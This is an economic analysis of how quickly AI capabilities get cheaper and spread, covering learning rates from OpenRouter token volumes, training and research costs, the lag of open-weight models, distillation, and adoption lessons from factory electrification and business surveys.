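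A similar test for AI models would compare kinds of work that are equally hard but differ in popularity. Programming makes up about half of the tokens that OpenRouter can classify by use, and translation and trivia make up much less. The cost of a fixed level of performance should fall faster in programming than in less popular fields if volume drives costs down, and at about the same rate in all of them if general research does.

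### A learning rate for AI

OpenRouter's figures can be used to calculate an illustrative learning rate. Tokens per week grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion in two years and eight months, a factor of about 13,700. That is 13.7 doublings, or about 5.15 a year. Wright's law uses cumulative output instead of weekly output, but the two double equally often when output grows at a steady exponential rate.

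If the price falls 71% a year, it is multiplied by 0.29 each year. With 5.15 doublings a year, each doubling multiplies the price by 0.29^(1/5.15), or 0.79, which is a learning rate of 21%. If the price instead falls thirteenfold a year, each doubling multiplies it by 0.61, a learning rate of 39%.

The first result is almost the same as Wright's figure for aeroplanes, but the agreement may be a coincidence. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and AI companies learn from all their customers. Epoch AI's estimate of capacity for agent work covers the world's AI chips, and its 4.6-fold growth is only 2.2 doublings a year. The same price falls then imply much higher learning rates:

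| Yearly fall in price | Learning rate with OpenRouter's tokens | Learning rate with capacity for agent work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 9% | 21% |
| 71% (Zhang and colleagues) | 21% | 43% |
| 92% (thirteenfold) | 39% | 69% |

Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products, so OpenRouter's growth is not simply a small company taking business from larger ones. But a token in 2026 is a different product from a token in 2024, because agents, which reread their own work many times, now dominate the largest applications on OpenRouter. Some of the growth in tokens is therefore repetition that involves little new work.

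The biggest problem is that lower prices also increase output. Suppose research cuts prices by 71% a year however much AI people use, each halving of the price doubles the number of tokens people buy, and the market would grow tenfold a year at constant prices. The price cuts multiply output by 3.4 and market growth multiplies it by ten, so output grows about 35-fold a year. The calculation would then give a learning rate of about 21%, even though none of the price decline came from producing more tokens.

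### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye conclude that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology they compared. They estimate that it has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century before 1973.

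These multiples can't mean that one yearly factor is 18 times another, because 13 divided by 18 is less than one, and the price of batteries would have risen. They make sense as ratios of exponential rates. The rate for AI is ln 13, or 2.56 a year, and a rate 18 times smaller is 0.14, a fall of 13% a year. Converting all the multiples the same way gives these approximate figures:

| Technology | Fall per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
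|---|---|---|
| AI at a given score | 92% | 2.7 |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 11 |
| Computing | 35% | 16 |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 48 |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 5% | 145 |

The figure for AI is the cheapest price on sale for a fixed benchmark score, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product for every buyer. An average price across the AI market would be more comparable. At the 40% yearly fall reported in *The Price of Intelligence*, AI would rank between DNA sequencing and computing. At the 71% that Zhang and colleagues found, AI would still rank first, but its price would be falling only about twice as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

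The age of the technology matters too. The AI data cover its first five years on the market, and the price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new, while the figure for electricity is an average over a century. The cost of DNA sequencing fell as fast as AI's average in at least one year. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks costs at the laboratories it funds, put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $3.1 million in January 2008 and about $230,000 a year later. This 13-fold fall came when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. AI has kept up this pace for several years, which DNA sequencing did not.

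Wright's law also allows a comparison of learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of output. US electricity use doubled about every ten years for much of the twentieth century before 1973. A price that falls 5% a year falls about 38% in ten years, which would be electricity's learning rate. That is almost the same as the 39% for AI at the thirteenfold rate. Neither figure separates the effect of output from the effect of time, and the AI figure depends heavily on using OpenRouter's tokens to measure output. But AI may be getting cheaper so much faster than electricity did mostly because its use doubles every ten weeks instead of every ten years.

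## What it costs to build and copy a capability

Building the next AI capability gets more expensive every year, even though using an existing one gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if this year's best model costs $100 million to train, the best model three years from now will cost about $4.3 billion. The computation used in these training runs has grown faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the difference comes from chips delivering more computation per dollar.

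A capability will spread slowly if every follower has to pay the same bill, and quickly if followers can copy most of the work.

### Research costs more than the final training run

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals cover serving customers as well as development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in total in 2025, with 42% going to computing for research and training and 28% to inference.

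Developers use most of their research computing for experiments to find out which methods work and whether they still work at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from press reports that experiments used more of OpenAI's computing in 2024 than final training runs and inference combined. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's computing bill that year, although *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts the share at close to half or higher now.

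A follower who knew exactly which methods had worked could skip the experiments and pay only for the final run. Some of this knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and because a rival's success shows that a capability is achievable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training computation.

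Followers still pay for a lot of research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower who learned every detail of a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while its first developer stays ahead. In their model, a developer who invests i dollars in training computation gets performance

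p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Improving either function has an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, in which a given amount of money buys higher performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had described the same two effects for methods that let models learn from less data.

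The access effect can be large. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The leader benefits from the same cheaper chips and better algorithms as its followers and has more money to spend on them, so it reaches new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to close the gap where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by being ahead. In direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a small lead may be worth a great deal.

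Pilz and colleagues don't put numbers on the lag, but Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose performance depends only on the training budget multiplied by the efficiency of chips and algorithms. If the leader's budget is L and the follower's is S, efficiency improves g-fold a year, and both budgets grow r-fold a year, then

lag in years = ln(L/S) / ln(g × r)

Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49 times a year, and Epoch AI estimates that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Together these cut the cost of developing a given capability by a factor (g) of about 4.5 a year. If the leader's and follower's budgets both grow 3.5 times a year (r), a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is about ten months behind. If the follower's budget never grew, it would need about a year and a half to match today's best model, and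 its lag would lengthen by about ten months for each year the leader's budget kept growing.

A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet the best open-weight models, many from Chinese developers with small budgets, are less than ten months behind on most tests, so followers must be getting help that the formula leaves out.

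### How fast it gets cheaper to match an earlier model

A follower's training may get cheaper much faster than threefold a year. An analysis from December 2025 estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to about 60-fold a year. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. At five-point steps on the index, it tracks the smallest training run to have reached each score so far and fits a line to the logarithm of the computation. The lower figure is the median rate across these lines, and the higher is an average that gives more weight to the scores with the most data.

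The individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic argued that this spread makes the method unreliable, and that the results depend on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic said the developers of these models had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation, so later developers could beat them with much less, even without any great advance in methods. Leaving out both models lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the second objection.

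The method can still mislead. Grok 3 was the starting point for one score, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less computation, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. The method also picks the smallest run at each score, so if Epoch AI underestimated a model's computation, that model is likely to end up on the line. And newer models may owe some of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks.

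Reasoning models shift cost from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training computation, a decline of roughly 40-fold a year. But it costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and its answers are much longer.

The two sides were close by the end of the exchange. The analysis's final overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low and forecast that the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. A 10- to 20-fold figure seems a fair guess for the final training run.

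The follower's total cost falls much less than the cost of the final training run. Suppose a leader spent $3 billion on a model, $400 million of it on the final run and $2.6 billion on experiments. A year later the same run costs a sixteenth as much, or $25 million. If the follower needs a tenth of the leader's experiments, it spends another $260 million. Its total of $285 million is about a tenth of the leader's, and a free training run would reduce the follower's total by only 9%.

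### How far behind open-weight models are

When a developer releases a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long such models take to catch up with the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, he finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and counts the days between the two releases.

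On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The figure therefore depends on the date of measurement. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

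These figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to match today's best model. Kimi scored 337 in December and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Any estimate of how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368 is a forecast that depends on budgets and chip supplies, which may change.

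Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on a broad capability index since January 2026, about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But cybersecurity may not always spread more slowly than other skills. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 but matched one from February 2026 on cybersecurity.

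Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that these models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. Tuning to the public tests would produce this difference, though the two groups may also test different skills.

Once a model's parameters are public, users pay to run it but pay nothing towards its development. In October, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer can monitor or cut off customers who use a model through its own service, but can't take back parameters it has released.

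Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The comparison used GPQA, MMLU, Artificial Analysis's index and Chatbot Arena, which mostly test short answers. These smaller models may take longer to match the frontier on agent tasks that last many hours.

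### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model by paying for access, collecting many of its answers and training on them. Developers often do something similar when they distil their own large models into smaller ones.

A model's answers cost little compared with the model itself. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi costs $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, 4 billion output tokens cost $80,000 and 100 billion cost $2 million.

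Distillation loses more of the original's ability as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, show the pattern:

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
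| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still scored 83.9% on MATH, an easier set of problems, but did little better than guessing on GPQA's four-choice science questions. Someone who looked only at MATH would think the copy was nearly as good as the original.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. The follower still has to build its own practice environments for reinforcement learning, since a model probably can't learn to reason well across many settings by imitation alone. The leader can also keep its strongest model private or sell it only to selected customers.

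A several-fold saving would roughly account for the short lags. If budgets differ tenfold and distillation cuts costs fourfold, the effective gap is 2.5-fold, and the formula gives a lag of four months instead of ten. A fivefold saving gives three months. This match suggests that distillation explains the short lags, but any other saving of the same size, such as from leaked methods, would fit equally well.

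The size of the effect is also politically disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and US security agencies have made similar accusations against Chinese developers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that Moonshot instead attributes the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 to its own changes in model design and training. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation.

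Raschka's figures partly support 佘. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out and K3.1 Pro was 64, so the lag shrank when distillation should have become harder. But these are only two releases from one developer, and Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences were in place or got around them afterwards. The evidence rules out the idea that Chinese developers only copy, but it doesn't show how much slower they would be if they couldn't copy.

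### Recovering the cost before the copies arrive

The leader has only a short time to earn back what it spent. Zhang and colleagues find that each frontier model version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves in about twelve weeks, and that after a year the typical version keeps only about 4% of its early share. They attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer versions from other developers, most of the rest to the developer's own later models, and almost none to competitors' price cuts.

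The share halves in about nine weeks in programming but takes about seven months in role-play. In translation it doesn't fall, perhaps because existing models translate well enough for most buyers.

A version's sales can hold nearly steady even as its share shrinks. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large developers, and at their growth rates the same version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

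An invented example shows how much this matters for the average cost per use, F/N + c. Suppose a leader spends $3 billion to develop a model, a follower spends $300 million to match it, and running each task costs either of them 50 cents. The model starts with 100 million tasks a week and stays on sale for 16 months. Without market growth, use halves every twelve weeks and the model completes about 1.7 billion tasks. If the market grows fast enough to keep use steady, it completes about 7 billion.

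| | 1.7 billion tasks | 7 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, $3 billion | $2.26 | $0.93 |
| Follower, $300 million | $0.68 | $0.54 |
| Firm that downloads the model | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Higher volume narrows the leader's cost disadvantage. At 7 billion tasks, the leader's average cost is 39 cents above the follower's, compared with $1.58 at the lower volume. A follower with a tenth of the leader's sales would have the same average cost as the leader, and followers tend to sell less. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI.

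The leader will find it harder to recover its costs if the price collapses when an open-weight model catches up. Kimi currently lags by 93 days, and in the market that doesn't grow, the leader's model completes about 930 million tasks in that time. To recover $3 billion from those tasks, the leader has to charge about $3.73 each, more than seven times what a task costs to run. If it charges less, it needs customers who stay after a cheaper equivalent appears, and many do. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which costs collapse once an open-weight model can do a task, while closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks that people still pay for.

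Developers may not recover the whole cost from one version, and may not need to. Zhang and colleagues separate the value of a version, which falls 96% a year, from the value of the capability a developer carries into its next models, which falls only about 40% to 50% a year. Spending on experiments that teach a developer something lasting goes partly toward the second. No developer discloses how its spending divides between the two, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a company has to earn its money back. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Investors can't tell how much of that loss paid for knowledge that will still be useful in two years and how much paid for models that rivals will overtake within months.

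## What history and surveys say about adoption

A rival can match a new model within months, but customers may need much longer to put it to use. Low prices and quick copying only make a capability available. It spreads when people change what they do in order to use it, and with earlier technologies that often took decades.

### Why the using industries set the pace

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for something that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in a 1995 article. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their explanation that such a technology opens up opportunities instead of supplying finished solutions. The electric motor cut energy costs and also made better factory layouts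 possible, but engineers still had to invent those layouts industry by industry.

These follow-on inventions are often unprofitable for the people who would make them. Suppose a software firm could spend $10 million on an AI system for handling insurance claims, and the system would save insurers $15 million. If the insurers keep $5 million of that and the AI developer collects $4 million in usage fees, the software firm gets only $6 million, so it doesn't build the system even though the savings exceed the cost. Even if the developer gave its model away, the software firm would only break even.

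Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg turned the idea into a model of economic growth in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In the model, a new technology affects the economy only after people have developed enough compatible inputs. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall, and growth picks up afterward.

### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example in a 1990 article that compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, restates the evidence. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and these are the shares of US factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors afterwards:

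| Year | Share from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Early electric motors changed little inside the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. At first, owners who bought electric motors put them where the engine had been. At a Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

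Factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others. But most of these gains required a new building, and David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it didn't pay to replace old plants that still worked.

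An invented example shows why. An old steam-powered plant costs $100 to run per batch of goods. A new electric plant would cost $80 to run, including $5 for electricity, and building either kind of plant adds $30 a batch. A firm that needs a new factory chooses electricity, because an electric plant would cost $110 a batch and a steam plant $130. A firm that already owns the steam plant keeps it, because running it costs only $100. Even if electricity were free, the new plant would cost $105 a batch, and the firm would still keep the old one.

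Price did matter, however. By David's figures, the real price of electric power fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, a total fall of about 81% in 28 years. The price of reaching a fixed AI benchmark score, falling thirteenfold a year, would drop that much in about eight months. Electricity became cheap late, so its history isn't a clear example of people being slow to use a cheap technology.

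Manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only in the 1920s. For about three decades before that, output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright also credit a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave owners another reason to reorganise.

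This is one episode in one country, and most of the evidence describes whole industries, which makes it hard to tell whether electricity raised productivity or whether well-run firms electrified sooner. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the census records of individual factories were destroyed, and fills some of the gap with a new dataset of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

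The economist Jack Triplett objected to comparing computers with electricity because computer prices had fallen much faster. This objection applies even more strongly to AI. David replied that the history is still relevant because the pace of change depends on how hard it is to alter the rest of the production system. He also warned against using the adoption curve for electric motors to predict the one for computers, since private decisions and public policy shape each curve.

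### The productivity J-curve

A slow start may partly reflect poor measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on things national accounts measure badly, such as new processes and training.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten workers to redesign its processes, and output falls to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, although the ten workers have been building something valuable. Two years later everyone is back in production and output is $12 million. Statisticians record a 33% rise, which is too high because they don't count the redesigned processes as an input. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

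Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US data for hidden investment in computer hardware and software and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The adjustment depends on their estimate of firms' hidden investment, which nobody observes directly.

The J-curve can explain why good investments look bad at first, but a firm that spends two years on a redesign that never works shows the same early dip. Weak productivity figures a few years into a new technology are therefore poor evidence for or against it.

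### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It estimates adoption lags, meaning the time between a technology's invention and a country's first use of it. Many countries have no record of the date of first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew afterward. Growth is steep just after adoption and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent start.

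The average adoption lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010), and the median was 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

The method is unreliable for individual countries. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, 394 had estimated adoption dates more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these, along with 51 imprecise estimates. Part of the trend toward shorter lags may also come from the data ending in 2003, since a technology invented in 1980 can't show a 40-year lag by then. But the cutoff can't explain the whole trend, because lags were also shrinking among much older technologies.

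Adoption lags can't keep shrinking at a constant rate either. Personal computers took an estimated 14 years to reach Singapore. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented 33 years after the personal computer would reach Singapore with no lag.

These lags measure first arrival, so a country with a few thousand telephones has adopted the telephone even if most people have never used one. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) separates arrival from eventual use for 25 technologies. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but fell further behind in how widely people used it. Anyone with an internet connection can reach AI, so its arrival lag is close to zero in most of the world, and nearly all the uncertainty is about how much people will use it.

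### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of AI use give very different answers depending on whom they count.

| Who is counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US employees, at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
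| US employees, daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| US firms | December 2026 | about 25% |

The first two rows come from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They differ because large firms are more likely to use AI. If one firm of 100 people uses AI and nine firms of ten people don't, 10% of firms use it, but 53% of workers are in a firm that does. The 41% comes from a survey of individuals described in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and can include people who use a chatbot at work without their employer knowing. The employee figures are from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Fortune reported the latest Census figure in December 2026.

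Some of the apparent growth in AI adoption comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements counts as a user. Allen reports that adoption grew 68% in the year to September 2025, before the change.

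Firms have predicted their own use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The figure of about 25% in December 2026 is slightly above that expected range.

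Many technologies have spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 25% in a year, which is about a 1.5-fold rise in the odds. If AI follows the same curve at that pace, roughly half of US firms would use it by about the middle of 2029. Going from 5% to 50% would take about seven years, compared with about 20 for electric motors.

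This comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electric motors. The figure for motors was the share of factory power they supplied, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI for anything. A closer equivalent would be the share of all work that people do with AI. The 16% of employees who use AI daily are a better upper limit on that share than the 53% who use it at least a few times a year.

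Use also varies widely by industry. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the Census figures in Fortune. Their work is already digital, and in software a test can often check the result.

### Company profits and freelance projects

Companies' use of AI has grown more than its effect on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Because the question is about any effect, that share would not change if the companies already benefiting had doubled their gains. Competition can also hide a real gain. If every insurer uses AI to cut $10 from the cost of handling a claim, they may all end up charging $10 less, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged. Firms early in a J-curve also pay for the redesign before they gain from it. Still, if AI were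 quickly making most firms much more productive, more of them would probably have noticed by now.

The best agents improved much faster than adoption grew. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, while the share of US firms using AI rose by less than half.

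The two figures measure different things, and neither directly predicts the other. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files because the client has already separated it from the rest of the business. Most work inside a company doesn't come in that form.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks that its staff do. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of the six had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. This is one small research organisation judging by its own standard, but the result suggests that models still fall short of a competent colleague despite top benchmark scores and a sixteenfold gain on freelance projects.

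### When checking takes a quarter of the human's time

Even a rise from 21% to 41% may decide whether an agent is worth using at all. Suppose inference costs 3% of what a person would charge, in line with the low estimate for software agents, and a person needs a quarter of the usual time to check the result. If the check finds a failure, a person does the job from the beginning. Let c be the cost of inference, v the cost of checking and p the agent's chance of success, with both costs as fractions of the human cost. The average cost is then

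c + v + (1 − p)

Using the agent saves money only if p is greater than c + v, which is 28% here. These are the average costs as a share of the human cost:

| Agent's success rate | Inference at 3% | Free inference | Checking time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 125.5% | 122.5% | 113% |
| 21% | 107% | 104% | 94.5% |
| 41% | 87% | 84% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 35% | 25.5% |
| 100% | 28% | 25% | 15.5% |

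At a 21% success rate, a firm does better to ignore the agent, even if the agent is free. At 41%, using the agent saves the firm 13%. The success rates match the Remote Labor Index, but the costs are assumptions, and other kinds of work may need more or less checking.

Cheaper inference hardly lowers the total cost of a job if the work still has to be checked. An eight-hour job that costs $960 when a person does it would cost $268.80 with an agent that always succeeds: $28.80 for inference and $240 for checking. If the price of inference fell thirteenfold in a year, the total would still be about $242. Unless checking gets cheaper, the total can't fall below $240, so the agent makes the job at most four times cheaper even though its inference costs only 3% as much as a person.

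The need for checking can also keep experts scarce. A person who only checks can finish four jobs in the time one job used to take. If the lower price increases demand more than fourfold, there won't be enough checkers, and their pay will rise.

Firms can check a sample of jobs instead of all of them. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time and a person checks one job in five. The average cost falls from 33% of the human cost to 9%, but 4% of all jobs now go out with an undetected failure. Since the firm saves 24% of the human cost per job, sampling pays only if a bad job costs less than six times what a person would have charged, or $5,760 for the $960 job. A wrong colour on a web page costs far less than that, but a mistake in a contract may cost far more.

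### Computer vision as an earlier cost barrier

Cost held back computer vision, an earlier kind of AI. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT and IBM found that, of the wages US firms paid for tasks computer vision could do, only 23% were for tasks the firms could profitably automate.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad. A camera system that took over this check would save at most about $14,400 a year, far less than the cost of building and maintaining it. Someone would have to collect pictures and train a model for that particular task, a fixed cost that a large food company could spread over many sites but the bakery couldn't. They estimated that even if costs fell 20% a year, it would take decades for most tasks of this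 kind to become worth automating.

General models have removed much of that barrier, because one developer pays to train a model that can inspect flour, X-rays and roof tiles. The bakery can now photograph an ingredient and ask a model about it for well under a cent. Estimates from the period of custom-built systems are therefore a poor guide to what is affordable now. But a baker still has to take the photograph, and may smell the problem sooner. When a model costs almost nothing to use, small inconveniences like this often decide whether anyone uses it.

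### Barriers that remain when inference is free

Cheap inference speeds up only the part of a process that AI does. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, one spent working on the file and nine waiting for approvals. If an agent does all the work in a minute, the claim still takes nine days. To settle it in one day, the insurer has to change who approves what, which may mean retraining staff and persuading managers to give up some decisions. Like the mill that replaced its engine with a motor, the insurer gets most of the gain only after it reorganises.

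Agents also need the information employees have. A new employee gets accounts on the company's systems and learns the rest from colleagues. An agent may not have permission to open customer records, and some of what it needs may not be written down. A company can fix both problems, but that takes lawyers, security staff and time, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce the need for them.

Someone also has to pay for mistakes. If one contract in 500 contains an uncaught error that costs $200,000, the expected loss is $400 per contract, almost 14 times the $28.80 of inference in the eight-hour job. Law firms have insurance for their lawyers' mistakes, and they may keep a lawyer on every contract until insurers cover agents' work on similar terms. More reliable agents would reduce this cost, but lower inference prices wouldn't.

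Developers sometimes withhold a capability from paying customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A pause at one company delays customers only until a rival sells something as good. If every leading developer withheld the same capability, buyers would have to wait for open-weight models, which trail the best public models by a few months on most tests and unreleased models by longer.

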